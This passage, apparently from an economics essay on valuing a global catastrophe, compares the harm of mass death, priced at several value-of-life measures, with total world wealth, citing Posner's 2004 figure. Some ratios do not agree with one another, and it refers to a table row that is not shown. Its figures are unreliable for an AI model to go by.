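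It is less certain that the harm exceeds world wealth. The harm is about 200 times world wealth at the US value of life, 30 times at the income-adjusted value and 7 times if only output counts. Posner's total equals today's world wealth, but this is a coincidence, since he wrote in 2004, when the world had far less wealth and fewer people. With today's population, his method would give $820 trillion, or more if his $50,000 figure rose with inflation.

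The harm would also be smaller if fewer people died. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cost $11.6 quadrillion at the US value of life, the same as in the fourth row. At the income-adjusted value it would cost about $1.9 quadrillion, only three times the world's wealth. A modest change in the assumptions could close that gap if the world could use all of its wealth to pay. But in the simple model a forced sale raises at most $150 trillion, and the harm would be more than 12 times that amount.
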